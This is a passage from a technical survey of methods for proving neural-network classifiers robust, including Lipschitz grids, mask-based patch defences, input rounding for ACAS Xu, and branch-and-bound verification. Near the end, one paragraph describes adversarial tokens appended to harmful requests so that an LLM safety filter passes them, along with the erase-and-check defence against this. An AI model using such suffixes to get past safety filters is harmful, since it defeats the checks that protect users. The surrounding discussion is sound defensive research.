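(w(a) + w(b))/2 − K × (b − a)/2.

The output cannot go below this height anywhere between a and b. Over the whole interval, the lines form a sawtooth. DeepGO next tests the input at the tip of the lowest tooth, which replaces that tooth with two shallower ones. The height of the lowest tip is a lower bound on the true minimum, and the lowest tested value is an upper bound. The search stops when the two bounds are within a user-set tolerance of each other.

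In the earlier one-pixel example, three tests at whole grey levels missed the failure around a = 0.5. The lead changes by at most 10 per grey level, and DeepGO needs a constant above the smallest valid one, so this example uses K = 12. Tests at a = −1 and a = +1 both give a lead of 1, and the lower bound between them falls to 1 − 12 = −11 at a = 0. Testing a = 0 also gives a lead of 1, which raises the lowest points of the bound to −5, at a = −0.5 and a = 0.5. The search tests one of these points and then, if necessary, the other, so it finds the misclassification by the fifth test.

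If the lead had stayed at 1 throughout, a proof would have needed tests less than a sixth of a level apart. Where the lead is 6, tests just under one level apart are enough. Varying the spacing with the lead therefore takes fewer tests than a uniform grid, whose spacing has to suit the smallest lead.

For two pixels, DeepGO nests one search inside another. It fixes the first pixel at a trial value, searches over the second, and uses the minimum it finds as the test result for that value. Each additional pixel adds a level of nesting, which multiplies the number of tests but only adds to the error.

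DeepGO only has to run the network, so the number of neurons affects it much less than it affects tools that translate each neuron into constraints. On a two-input network with 1,000 neurons, DeepGO took 1.8 seconds. SHERLOCK, which combines local search with constraint solving, took almost 8 minutes, and Reluplex ran out of time. Ruan and colleagues took the SHERLOCK and Reluplex results from an earlier paper, which used a more powerful computer. In the image tests, DeepGO let 8 chosen pixels of a 14 by 14 digit take any value from black to white and kept the other 188 fixed. For one picture of a zero, the network's confidence started at 99.95% and could fall no lower than 74.36%. The confidences for all classes add up to 100%, so no other class could overtake zero, even allowing for the search's tolerance of 5 percentage points. With a different network and group of pixels, the confidence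 in a nine could fall to 1.8%, and the network then classified the image as an eight. None of the seven networks was safe on every image and pixel group tested.

DeepGO's guarantee depends on K being large enough, which one of its options doesn't ensure. To speed up the search, Ruan and colleagues suggest replacing K with the steepest slope between neighbouring tested points, multiplied by a factor greater than 1. They argue that this estimate exceeds the true constant in the limit, as the tested points fill the interval, but a real search stops long before then. In the one-pixel example, the tests at −1, 0 and +1 all give 1, so the steepest slope and any multiple of it are 0. The search would stop there, with the result that the lead is 1 everywhere. A search that uses this estimate can still find real failures, but it doesn't prove that there are none.

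### Grids for changes to a few pixels

Wu and colleagues exclude L0 from their guarantees because a finer grid does not reduce the L0 distance between grid points and the inputs that lie between them. Such an input may differ slightly from the nearest grid point in all n pixels, and its L0 distance from that point is then n, however small the grid's step.

*Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Wu and colleagues, 2018) avoids this by using L0 only to decide which pixels may change. For a given number t, the method takes every set of t pixels, lays a grid over all combinations of their values from 0 to 1, and keeps the other pixels fixed. Distance between these combinations has its ordinary meaning, so a finer grid does reduce the error. The lowest confidence on the grid can exceed the true minimum by at most the Lipschitz constant times half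 the diagonal of a grid cell.

The tool, L0-TRE, starts with t = 1 and finds the grid point where confidence in the original class is lowest. If the class is unchanged there, the tool rules out adversarial examples with t changed pixels and moves on to t + 1. Otherwise, that grid point is an adversarial example.

This check needs an extra condition to be a proof. Confidence in the original class may fall further between grid points than on them, and the point where it is lowest may not be misclassified even when another point is. For example, the classification is unchanged if the original class has 40% and two rivals have 30% each, but it changes if the original class has 45% and a single rival has 55%. It would be enough to require that the lowest confidence on the grid, minus the grid error, is above 50%, because no rival could then be ahead anywhere.

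The number of pixel sets grows roughly as n^t, so t has to stay small. Ruan and colleagues ran the method on 5,300 digits of 14 by 14 pixels up to t = 3, and on 2,400 digits of 28 by 28 pixels up to t = 2. On the smaller digits, the round with t = 1 took less than 0.1 seconds per image and gave an estimated average safe radius of 1.97 pixels, compared with a final estimate of 2.1. Small sets of pixels were enough because the networks were fragile. To prove that a network withstands changes to any ten pixels, the method would have to go through every set of ten.

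### Where Lipschitz constants come from

All these results require knowing the constant. The simplest way to get one is to find a constant for each layer and multiply them. A layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix has an L2 constant equal to the matrix's largest singular value, which is the greatest factor by which it can lengthen any input. Under L-infinity, the constant is the largest row sum of the weights' absolute values. ReLU has a constant of 1 in both norms because it never moves two numbers farther apart.

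The product is a valid upper bound but usually far too high, because it assumes that the change one layer amplifies most is also the change the next layer amplifies most. For example, suppose one layer multiplies its first number by 10 and its second by 0.1, and after a ReLU, another layer multiplies the first by 0.1 and the second by 10. Each layer has a constant of 10, so the product is 100, but the second layer reverses the first layer's scaling, so the true constant is 1. A grid based on the product would have a step 100 times finer than necessary. Five such pairs in a row have a product of 10 billion, but their true constant is still 1.

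Calculating the exact constant is impractical for large networks. A ReLU network is made of flat pieces, each with its own slope, and the constant is the steepest slope. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the size of the network. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a systematic review, reports that the problem is NP-hard. Even approximating the constant is hard under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption that certain logic problems take exponential time to solve.

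Sampling takes much less computation, but it gives a lower bound on the constant, and a robustness proof needs an upper bound. A program can measure the slope at a million inputs and take the steepest, but the network may be steeper at an input that wasn't sampled. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) note in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* that estimates from automatic differentiation, the standard technique for calculating a network's slope at a given input, are useful in practice but are not strict upper bounds. Multiplying the result by a safety factor does not solve the problem, because every sampled slope can be zero, as in the one-pixel example, and then no factor is large enough.

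A milder form of the same error can affect the product of layer constants. The usual way to find a large matrix's largest singular value is power iteration, which repeatedly applies the matrix to a trial vector until the vector settles on the direction that the matrix stretches most. Stopping before then gives a constant that is slightly too small, because the measured stretch is still below the maximum.

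### Tighter upper bounds

LipSDP, a method from 2019, gets a tighter upper bound by treating the layers together. It follows the difference between two arbitrary inputs through the network. At each ReLU neuron, the difference that comes out is between 0 and 1 times the difference that went in. LipSDP writes this as one inequality per neuron, multiplies each inequality by a weight, and adds them up. For suitable weights, the sum implies that the network's output difference is at most L times as large as its input difference. A semidefinite program, a kind of optimisation over matrices, searches for the weights that give the smallest L.

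In the example of two layers that undo each other, a separate weight for each neuron gives the exact constant, L = 1. A variant that takes less computation uses one shared weight for a whole layer and gives about 50, which is half the product of the layer constants. *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks* (2026) points out that the method's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so for networks in general even the full method finds only an upper bound on the constant.

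The choice of weights affects soundness as well as tightness. An earlier version of LipSDP also allowed weights that link different neurons, but researchers later reported counterexamples to that version. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) uses only one weight per neuron for this reason. A grid proof that relied on a bound from the faulty version could certify an unsafe region as safe, even if the grid points had been tested carefully.

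The large matrix in LipSDP takes far more computation to handle as the network gets deeper. Xu and Sivaranjani split the problem into a sequence of small ones, one per layer, so that the computation grows in proportion to the number of layers. Their fastest variant solves each small problem with a formula instead of by optimisation, but its bounds are looser.

They also replace the global constant, which holds for all inputs, with a local one that holds only in a ball around a given input. The method computes the range of values each neuron can receive while the input stays in the ball. Suppose a ReLU neuron receives 3 at the centre and that value changes by at most 10 per unit of input distance. At radius 0.2, the value stays between 1 and 5, so the neuron is always on and its slope is exactly 1. At radius 0.4, the range is −1 to 7, so the method has to allow for every slope between 0 and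 1. Narrower slope ranges never make the bound worse. In the experiments, the local constant approached the network's actual slope at the centre as the ball shrank.

Local constants suit a grid because each test point needs a bound only for its own surroundings. But a constant that holds only up to radius 0.2 cannot prove that a larger ball is safe, even if the margin divided by the constant is 0.5. Xu and Sivaranjani's method is for feedforward networks and the L2 norm, so a proof for an L-infinity box would still require converting between the norms, which loosens the bound.

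### Networks built to have a small constant

Another solution is to limit the network's Lipschitz constant before training. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, so does the whole network. The L2 safe radius is then the margin divided by √2, which can be calculated with one run of the network. When that radius covers the region, a grid is unnecessary.

Brau and colleagues describe three ways to keep the layers within the limit. The first adds a penalty during training that pushes each weight matrix towards an orthogonal one, which preserves all lengths. The matrices usually end up only close to orthogonal, so the limit is not strictly enforced. The second trains unconstrained parameters and converts them to weights with a formula that always respects the limit. The third starts with orthogonal matrices and changes the training step so that they remain orthogonal.

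The limit restricts what a network can compute. Anil and colleagues prove that a network with ReLU and L2-limited weights cannot represent the absolute value function. That function has a slope of 1 or −1 almost everywhere, and ReLU removes part of the slope whenever it sets a number to zero. They replace ReLU with GroupSort, which sorts the numbers in small groups and discards none of them, and show that networks with GroupSort can approximate any function that respects the limit.

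Training must also produce large margins, or the certificates will be correct but close to zero. Training for large margins lowers accuracy. In *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025), a network trained for accuracy classifies 91.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The version trained for robustness classifies 74% correctly, and 64.3% of all the images are both correctly classified and provably robust.

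The proven radii are still small. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports on a network that classifies 81.6% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The share of images with a robustness proof is 70.6% at an L2 radius of 36/255, 57.2% at 72/255 and 42.5% at 108/255. A radius of 36/255 lets one colour value change by up to 36 levels if the others stay fixed, but if all 3,072 values change equally, each can change by about 0.65 of a level.

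These L2 proofs are much weaker when the region is an L-infinity box. The corners of a box of radius 2/255 are at an L2 distance of 2 × √3,072/255, or about 111/255, from its center. A ball that contains the box therefore needs a radius slightly larger than the largest of the three, so the L2 certificates can prove the box safe for at most 42.5% of the images. The same paper lists 62.7% for STAPS, a training method designed for such boxes. The L2-limited network may well be more robust than its certificates show, since it classified 68.8% of the images correctly under attack within the box.

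Size is no longer the main obstacle for these methods. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends them to networks with billions of parameters and to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with L2 radii of 36/255 and 1. Some of the comparisons at radius 1 used only 400 of the ImageNet classes because computing power was limited.

This approach is harder to apply to transformers, the networks behind current language models. Their attention layers multiply parts of the input by each other, and Brau and colleagues explain that such a layer has no Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs. The function x² has none either, because its slope, 2x, grows without limit. Between 0 and 1, however, the slope of x² is at most 2. Limiting the input range gives an attention layer a constant in the same way, but in a deep network that constant may be too large to be useful. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer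 with robustness proofs at radii comparable to those for convolutional networks, the older design used in most of the image results here.

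## The view that the perturbation family should be chosen so that few cases exhaust it

Pixel-sized steps and Lipschitz grids both start from a region in which every pixel can change independently, and for ordinary images both need more tests than a computer can run. Other methods first narrow the set of changes. Turning a camera, for example, moves all the pixels of a photograph together, and a sticker on a road sign changes only one small area. Such a perturbation family can still be infinite, but a few hundred or a few thousand tests may cover it. Whether they do depends on conditions such as the shape of the classes or how a program rounds.

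### Testing only the corners

A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Suppose the inputs that a classifier puts in the original class form a convex set, and the perturbation region is a polytope, a flat-sided shape such as a box. Testing the corners of the region is then sound and complete, because every point of a polytope is a weighted average of its corners. If all the corners have the original class, so does every other point in the region, and if any corner has another class, the region is unsafe.

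Linear classifiers, whose scores are weighted sums of the pixel values plus a constant, always meet the condition, because the inputs on which the original class scores higher than a given rival all lie on one side of a flat boundary, and the overlap of these sides for all rivals is convex. The number of corners to test depends on the norm. An L1 ball of radius r in n dimensions has 2n corners, each of which raises or lowers a single input by r. An L-infinity box has 2^n, one for every combination of raised and lowered inputs, although for a linear classifier with two classes the signs of the weights show which corner is worst.

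In the earlier two-pixel example, the classifier is correct wherever a + b is below 1.5, and this region is convex. The four atomic manipulations are the corners of the L1 ball of radius 1, so testing them proves the whole ball safe, including fractional changes, even though the same four tests could not prove the box safe. The one-pixel example doesn't meet the convexity condition because its misclassified stretch lies between two correctly classified ones.

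*Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (2019) gives a way to check that a ReLU network is linear around a given input. The network computes a single linear formula as long as every neuron stays on or stays off, and the inputs that share one pattern of on and off neurons form a convex set. If all 2n corners of an L1 ball in n dimensions have the same pattern as its centre, the network is therefore linear on the whole ball. If the corners also share a class, every point inside has that class too. The ball has to be small because it can't extend past the point where any neuron switches, even if the switch doesn't change the class.

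Linearity also lets a proof cover more than the regions tested. *Provable robustness against all adversarial lₚ-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (2019) explains that a linear classifier that is safe on an L1 ball and on an L-infinity box is also safe on their convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of a point in the ball and a point in the box.

Changing a few pixels gives a region whose convex hull can be a polytope, though the region itself is not. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks* (2025) proves that at the corners of such a hull each value is either unchanged or at the end of its allowed range. If any two pixels in a 784-pixel greyscale image may take any value, there are about 20 billion combinations of pixels and levels but only 1,227,744 corners, provided no pixel is originally black or white. Testing those corners would be enough if the set of inputs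 assigned to the class were convex, but with an ordinary network, a middle grey may cause a failure that neither black nor white does.

### Parameter values at which the image changes

*Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) places no conditions on the network. Its tool, VeriVis, relies on the rounding that occurs when a program transforms an image. An angle of rotation can be any number, but the rotated image consists of whole pixels, so a slightly different angle often produces exactly the same image.

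For example, suppose a program shifts a single row of pixels to the right by s pixels, where s is any number from −2 to 2. It fills position j by copying the pixel nearest to position j − s in the original row. With s = 0.3, position 3 corresponds to 2.7 and keeps pixel 3. With s = 0.7, it corresponds to 2.3 and receives pixel 2. Since all positions are whole numbers, every pixel switches at the same shifts, which are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. These divide the range into five intervals, and the shifted row is identical throughout each one. Testing shifts of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 therefore covers every shift in the range, except perhaps the four switching points.

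At the switching points, the result depends on how the program rounds halves. If it always rounds them up, a shift of exactly 0.5 gives the same row as one of the neighbouring intervals. Some languages, including Python, round halves to the nearest even number. With the same shift, positions 1, 2, 3 and 4 then correspond to 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 and receive pixels 0, 2, 2 and 4. No other shift produces that row. Each switching point therefore needs its own test, which raises the total from five to nine.

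Pei and colleagues call the values to test "critical parameter values". They define these as an increasing list in which any value between two neighbours produces the same image as one of those neighbours. For a rotation, the list is long and its values are unevenly spaced. Each pixel moves along a circle around the centre of the image and changes place when it crosses a line halfway between two rows or columns, and different pixels cross these lines at different angles.

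The method tests only these crossing angles, and in exact arithmetic this can miss an image. Suppose the program rounds halves up, and consider the pixel just left of the centre in a 3 by 3 image, at (−1, 0). A rotation of exactly 30° takes it to (−0.87, −0.5), which rounds to (−1, 0). A rotation of exactly 60° takes it to (−0.5, −0.87), which rounds to (0, −1). At every angle in between, it lands on (−1, −1). No other pixel crosses a line in that interval, so all these angles give the same image, and neither test produces it. Adding one test angle inside each interval between crossings would catch the missed images, but would roughly double the number of tests.

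The result for shifts, rotations, scaling and shear (slanting the image) covers only nearest-pixel interpolation, where each new pixel copies one old one. Bilinear interpolation averages neighbouring pixels. If a one-pixel shift turns a black pixel white, its value passes through all 256 grey levels, changing 255 times instead of once. If the program doesn't round the averages to whole levels before passing them to the network, the number of different images is infinite and the method does not apply. VeriVis uses OpenCV, an image-processing library that defaults to bilinear interpolation for these transformations, so the proof holds only if the nearest-pixel mode is set.

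The other transformations don't use interpolation. Changing brightness adds a whole number of levels, changing contrast multiplies each level and rounds the result, smoothing uses windows of whole-number width, and reflection has three directions. Pei and colleagues give the following maximum numbers of cases for a 224 by 224 image, and the average time they needed for VGG-19, a photograph classifier similar to VGG16.

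| Transformation | Range | Cases | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | 3 directions | 3 | 1.1 |
| Average smoothing | windows of 2 to 10 pixels | 9 | 1.4 |
| Brightness | −100 to 100 levels | 200 | 5 |
| Shift | −10 to 10 pixels | 400 | 8.6 |
| Contrast | factor of 0.5 to 2 | 32,512 | 225.3 |
| Covering part of the image | any position | 33,856 | 238.4 |
| Rotation | −2° to 2° | 95,496 | 714.5 |
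| Scaling | factor of 0.99 to 1.01 | 244,036 | 1,798.9 |
| Shear | −0.01 to 0.01 | 250,000 | 1,863.5 |

The figure of 400 shifts looks slightly too low. Shifts of up to 10 whole pixels in either direction along each axis give 21 × 21 = 441 combinations, so 400 seems to leave out one end of each range.

VeriVis tests narrow ranges for the transformations with the most cases, but it only needs to run the classifier. It could therefore check five commercial image-recognition services whose internals are hidden, along with ten neural networks, and it found failures in all of them. For brightness, it found up to 64.8 times as many failures as a search that follows the network's gradient, the direction in which its error grows fastest.

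Pei and colleagues report that VeriVis verified 31.7% of images on average, so proofs were much rarer than failures. That figure comes from one network, MobileNet, and four transformations with at most four cases each. On 100,000 photographs, MobileNet kept its answer in every case for 28.5% under median smoothing, 31% under dilation (which enlarges bright areas), 32.8% under reflection and 34.6% under erosion (which enlarges dark areas). Its ordinary accuracy was 70.7%. The share of verified images was lower still for transformations with more cases. A small covering set therefore makes it easy to check whether the network is robust on an image, but does not make it likely that it is.

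### Rounding the inputs of a small network

VeriVis takes advantage of rounding that already happens, whereas Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, add a layer in front of the network that rounds each input to the nearest value on a fixed list. All the inputs that round to the same values form a cell, and the network's output is constant on each cell. Running the network once per cell is therefore an exact check of any property that concerns single outputs.

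Their example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its designers first calculated the advice as a table of about two gigabytes, which was too large for flight hardware. Other researchers compressed the table into 45 small networks that take up 2.4 megabytes. Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, the angle towards it, its heading and the two speeds. The table lists 32 distances, 41 values each for the angle and the heading, and 4 for each speed, giving 32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 combinations.

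Rounding inputs to the values in the table doesn't change the network's answers at any point it was trained on. Between those points, the aircraft receives the advice for the nearest one, which avoided collisions effectively in earlier simulations. The method therefore works only if the application tolerates the rounding and there are few enough cells to run the network on all of them.

Jia and Rinard could not obtain the original training data, so they trained two networks of their own. The larger has seven hidden layers of 100 neurons and matches the table on 98.54% of its entries. Running it on all 860,672 input combinations took 0.866 seconds, and the results can be used to check any number of properties. One property requires a "strong left" when a nearby intruder is in a certain position. Only 60 combinations fell within that property's limits, and running them took 0.002 seconds. ReluVal,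 which bounds the output over whole subregions, took 171 seconds to check the same property on the larger network, but it had the harder task of covering all the unrounded inputs.

The 60 combinations are not quite a covering set. The property applies to angles from −0.4 to −0.14 radians, and the table has an entry about every 0.157 radians. Two entries, −0.157 and −0.314, lie within that range. But an angle of −0.4 is closer to the next entry, −0.471, so the network receives −0.471 for an input the property covers. Jia and Rinard's formal definition includes such cases, which add at least 30 combinations to the 60. Running the whole table avoids the problem and takes less than a second.

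Rounding makes the network checkable but not stable, because two positions on either side of a cell boundary can still produce opposite advice, however close they are. Checking single decisions also does not show whether a series of them avoids a collision, since each turn changes the situation in which the network makes the next decision. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) notes that earlier work had used quantisation only for single decisions. It divides the positions and movements of the two aircraft into cells and works backwards from collisions to the situations that lead to them, a check that the compressed prototype failed.

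Images have too many inputs for this method, because each additional input multiplies the number of cells.

### Hiding or erasing what an attacker added

An attacker with a printed sticker can put any pattern in one small area of an image but cannot change the rest. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) defends against this attack by covering parts of the image with masks and comparing the classifier's predictions. The method needs a set of masks such that at least one completely hides the sticker, wherever it is.

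Suppose the patch is a square of 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of a 224 by 224 image. Along one axis, it can start at 224 − 32 + 1 = 193 positions. If k masks are available per axis, each one has to take care of 193/k positions, rounded up, and Xiang and colleagues calculate

- stride s = ⌈193/k⌉,
- mask width m = 32 + s − 1.

For k = 6, the stride is 33 and the masks are 64 pixels wide. They start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160, with the last one moved back to end at the edge of the image. The mask at 0 hides any patch that starts between 0 and 32, the mask at 33 hides any that starts between 33 and 65, and so on up to 192. Across both axes, 36 masks cover 193 × 193 = 37,249 patch positions, whatever the patch contains.

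Hiding the patch is not enough, because nobody knows which of the 36 masked copies is the clean one. PatchCleanser decides as follows.

1. It classifies all 36 masked copies and, if they agree, returns their answer.
2. Otherwise, it takes each copy that disagrees with the most common answer and adds every mask in turn as a second mask. If the answer stays the same under all 36 second masks, PatchCleanser returns it.
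3. If no dissenting answer passes, it returns the most common one.

To certify an image, Xiang and colleagues apply every pair of masks to the clean image and check that the classifier is right each time. With 36 masks there are 36 × 37/2 = 666 pairs, counting each mask paired with itself. Passing all of them guarantees the right result for any patch in any position. This works because one of the masks, M, hides the patch. Under M, the attacked image is identical to the clean one, so the classifier is right with M alone and with M plus any second mask.

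Step 1 therefore cannot return a wrong answer, because the copy under M gives the right one. Step 2 cannot either. If some other mask leads to a wrong answer, adding M as the second mask hides the patch and restores the right answer, so the wrong answer does not hold under every second mask. Step 3 could return a wrong answer only if the right one were among the minority answers, but then step 2 would already have returned the right answer when it checked the copy under M.

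The certificate applies to this whole procedure, not to the classifier inside it. All 666 tests use the clean image, so they don't measure how the classifier responds to a visible patch. The certificate would still be valid even if a patch fooled the classifier every time it was run on the unmasked image.

On ImageNet, PatchCleanser with a transformer-based classifier correctly classified 83.9% of unattacked images and certified 62.1% against a patch covering 2% of the image. The best earlier method in the comparison certified 26.0%. On CIFAR-10, PatchCleanser certified 89.1% against a 2.4% patch. Using fewer masks is faster, but each mask has to be larger. With two masks per axis, each would be 128 pixels wide and hide almost a third of the image. The most accurate setting took 672 milliseconds per image, while a faster one took 79 milliseconds and certified 44.3%.

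The classifier must recognise an object with up to two parts hidden, which is difficult for some objects. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied PatchCleanser to German traffic signs and certified only 1.7% of them with one normally trained network and 4.8% with another. A mask over the centre hides the digits that distinguish a limit of 30 from one of 50 or 80. Training the networks on signs covered by the same pairs of masks raised the certified shares to 53.5% and 60.0%, without changing the procedure or its proof. These results come from 2,000 test images and one training run per setting.

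Other successors change PatchCleanser's procedure. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends it to classifiers that assign several labels to one image. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a single round of masks, arranged so that k of them hide any given patch, and reports certifying up to 13.4% more than PatchCleanser. It describes PatchCleanser's running time as growing with the square of the number of masks, but this is only the worst case. PatchCleanser stops after the first round if its predictions on all the masked copies agree, as they usually do for an unattacked image.

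When the copies disagree, CertMask returns a class that appears exactly k times. But the patch remains visible in every copy whose mask doesn't cover it, and an attacker might make exactly k of those copies agree on one wrong class. Classifying clean images correctly with one mask applied does not rule this out, so a guarantee for the rule needs a further condition.

Text allows a simpler version of the same idea, because a program can erase an attacker's additions. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, consider an attacker who adds tokens (words or pieces of words) to a harmful request so that a safety filter lets it through. Their procedure, erase-and-check, runs the filter on the whole prompt and on copies without the last token, the last two tokens, and so on up to a limit d. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them.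 If the attacker appended at most d tokens, one of these versions is the original request, so the procedure rejects the prompt whenever the filter would flag that request by itself. For 20 tokens, 21 runs are enough. The certified detection rate equals the filter's detection rate on unattacked harmful requests, which was 92% with the language model Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with a smaller model trained for the task. The guarantee covers only harmful requests, and the procedure may reject harmless prompts by mistake. It also becomes slow when the attacker can insert tokens anywhere in the prompt, because it must then try erasing every subset of up to d tokens. With the smaller model, erasing up to six took 28 seconds per prompt.

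### Changes outside the chosen family

These guarantees cover only the manipulations in the chosen family. A proof for rotations of up to 2° does not apply to 2.1°, and a patch one pixel wider than expected can defeat the mask set above. The first mask ends at pixel 63 and the second begins at pixel 33, so neither hides all of a 33-pixel patch that occupies pixels 32 to 64 along one axis. Xiang and colleagues therefore advise users to overestimate the size of the patch. The certified share falls gradually as the estimate grows, and it remained above that of the earlier methods even when the assumed area was four times the real one.

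The share of images that can be certified depends on the shape and number of patches as well as their size. To cover every rectangle with up to 1% of the pixels, from long strips to squares, Xiang and colleagues needed masks of six shapes. They certified 49.8% of 500 ImageNet images this way, compared with 68.2% for squares alone. The share was 45.8% for two separate patches of 1% each and 63.2% for a single patch of 2%. Two patches also require more tests, because hiding them takes two masks and certification then requires testing every combination of up to four. With 36 masks, that is 66,711 combinations, compared with 666 for one patch.

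Pei and colleagues defend narrow families by arguing that attackers who can set every pixel freely are often unrealistic. That is a good argument for considering accidental changes such as a tilted camera or poor light. But such changes occur together, and separate proofs for each do not cover the combination. There are 95,696 cases to check if an image may undergo either a rotation or a change in brightness. Allowing both at once means testing every rotation at every brightness level, or about 19 million cases. At the speed reported for rotations, this would take almost 40 hours per image, and including the scaling factors would increase the time to about 1,100 years.

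Multiplying the cases is valid only if the program rounds after each transformation. If it combines the rotation and scaling into one calculation and rounds once, the image can change at other parameter values, and the combined family needs its own analysis. Either way, the separate results don't reliably predict the combined one. When Pei and colleagues combined smoothing, brightness and shifts, they found more failures than they would have got by multiplying the numbers for the separate transformations.

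The proof for PatchCleanser requires the attacked and clean images to be identical once a mask hides the patch. If the attacker can also change every other pixel by one grey level, the two images may still differ after masking, so the 666 tests on the clean image no longer prove anything about the attacked one. Each of the 666 masked images would need its own proof covering all independent changes of up to one grey level in the visible pixels.

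## The view that whole subregions or random samples should replace chosen points

Tests at chosen points don't by themselves cover the inputs in between, so some researchers consider them an unnecessary step. They directly calculate which outputs the network can produce over a whole subregion, and split the subregion when the result is too imprecise. Others draw inputs at random and accept a statement of probability instead of covering the whole region.

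### Interval bounds and splitting

Interval bounds are the simplest way to treat a region as a whole. A program starts with the lowest and highest values of each input and works out, layer by layer, the lowest and highest values that each neuron can take. If the lowest possible margin at the end is above zero, the whole region is safe. The calculation takes about as long as running the network twice, however many inputs the region contains.

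The weakness of the method shows up in a network with a single input x between −1 and 1 and the margin

1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

One of the two ReLUs is always zero, so the margin equals 1.5 − |x| and never falls below 0.5. Interval bounds fail to prove this. Each ReLU can reach 1, so the lower bound is 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. A margin that low would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time, but interval bounds don't account for both neurons depending on the same input.

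Splitting the region at zero solves the problem. Between 0 and 1, ReLU(−x) is always 0, so the lower bound is 1.5 − 1 − 0 = 0.5. The other half has the same lower bound, so both halves are safe.

This procedure is called branch and bound. For a general network it works as follows.

1. Calculate a lower bound on the margin over the subregion.
2. If the bound is above zero, mark the subregion as safe.
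3. If it is not, look for a misclassified input in the subregion. Finding one proves the whole region unsafe.
4. Otherwise, split the subregion and repeat the procedure on each part.

When every subregion is marked safe, the subregions form a covering set of cases instead of points. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes this kind of proof as a finite cover of the region with a bound on each piece.

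A subregion search that runs out of time still has a list of subregions it hasn't proved safe, so it returns "unknown". DLV's nine tests in an unsafe region all passed, and the result didn't show that parts of the region remained unproved.

### A Lipschitz grid is a special case of splitting

Chosen points can also prove the example safe. The margin is 1.5 at x = 0 and has a true Lipschitz constant of 1, so one test at the centre covers every input within 1.5, which is more than the whole region. But multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives 2 instead of 1. With that constant, the test covers only a radius of 1.5/2 = 0.75, and the inputs near both ends of the region remain unproved.

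A grid of three points is enough even with the constant 2. The points −2/3, 0 and 2/3 are the middles of three equal pieces of the region, and the margins there are about 0.83, 1.5 and 0.83. No input is more than 1/3 from the nearest of these points, so the margin can fall by at most 2 × 1/3, or about 0.67, and stays above 0.16 everywhere.

This calculation is branch and bound with equal pieces and a particular formula for the bound. In a uniform grid, each grid point sits in the middle of a cell whose farthest corner is half a diagonal, D/2, away. With g as the margin at the grid point and L_y and L_c as the constants of the two scores, the lower bound over the cell is

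g − (L_y + L_c) × D/2.

This is above zero when D is less than 2g/(L_y + L_c), which, apart from ties, is the condition Wu and colleagues place on their grid. A uniform grid with a Lipschitz bound is therefore a special case of splitting in which all pieces have the same size and use the same constants.

Using the same Lipschitz constants everywhere can make bounds looser than necessary. With only two pieces, the test points are −0.5 and 0.5, both with a margin of 1, and the constant 2 gives a lower bound of 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0, just short of the positive bound a proof needs. Interval bounds give 0.5 on the same two pieces because they are recalculated for each piece and account for the ReLU that is off there. A local Lipschitz constant is also calculated for each piece. The product of the layer constants falls to 1 on each half, which raises the bound to 0.5.

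### Linear relaxation

Interval bounds lose the connection between neurons that depend on the same input. Linear relaxation keeps part of it by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. Suppose a neuron receives a value z between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. Then ReLU(z) lies on or below the line

u × (z − l)/(u − l),

which joins the two ends of its graph, and on or above the line αz for any slope α between 0 and 1. Replacing each ReLU with one of its lines turns the lower bound on the margin into a weighted sum of the inputs, and the minimum of such a sum over a box is easy to calculate.

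In the first example, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. The x cancels when these bounds are added, leaving 1, so the margin is at least 0.5. This is the exact answer, and no splitting was necessary.

Linear relaxation isn't always this precise. Consider the margin

0.3 + ReLU(x + 0.1) − ReLU(x − 0.1)

for x between −1 and 1. The first ReLU is never smaller than the second, so the margin is always at least 0.3. Interval bounds give −0.6. Linear relaxation gives about −0.1 even with the best choice of α, because it has to bound one ReLU from below and the other from above, and the two lines do not cancel.

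A split settles this case too, and it can be on the state of a neuron instead of the value of an input. When the second ReLU is off, its term is zero and the margin is at least 0.3. When it is on, x is at least 0.1, so the first ReLU is also on and the margin is exactly 0.3 + (x + 0.1) − (x − 0.1) = 0.5.

Splitting on neurons suits images because they have too many pixels for a program to halve each one's range. According to Ladner and colleagues, the contest tool PyRAT splits the inputs of smaller networks and the ReLU neurons of larger ones. The contest's winner, α,β-CROWN, adjusts the slopes α to tighten its bounds and includes each split's on or off condition in the next calculation.

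Once every neuron has a fixed state, the network is linear on that piece and a program can find the lowest margin exactly. Branch and bound on neurons is therefore sound and complete for ReLU networks in exact arithmetic, given enough time. Each split can double the number of cases, so finishing a proof in a useful time depends on bounds tight enough to settle most pieces early.

### Visiting the linear pieces directly

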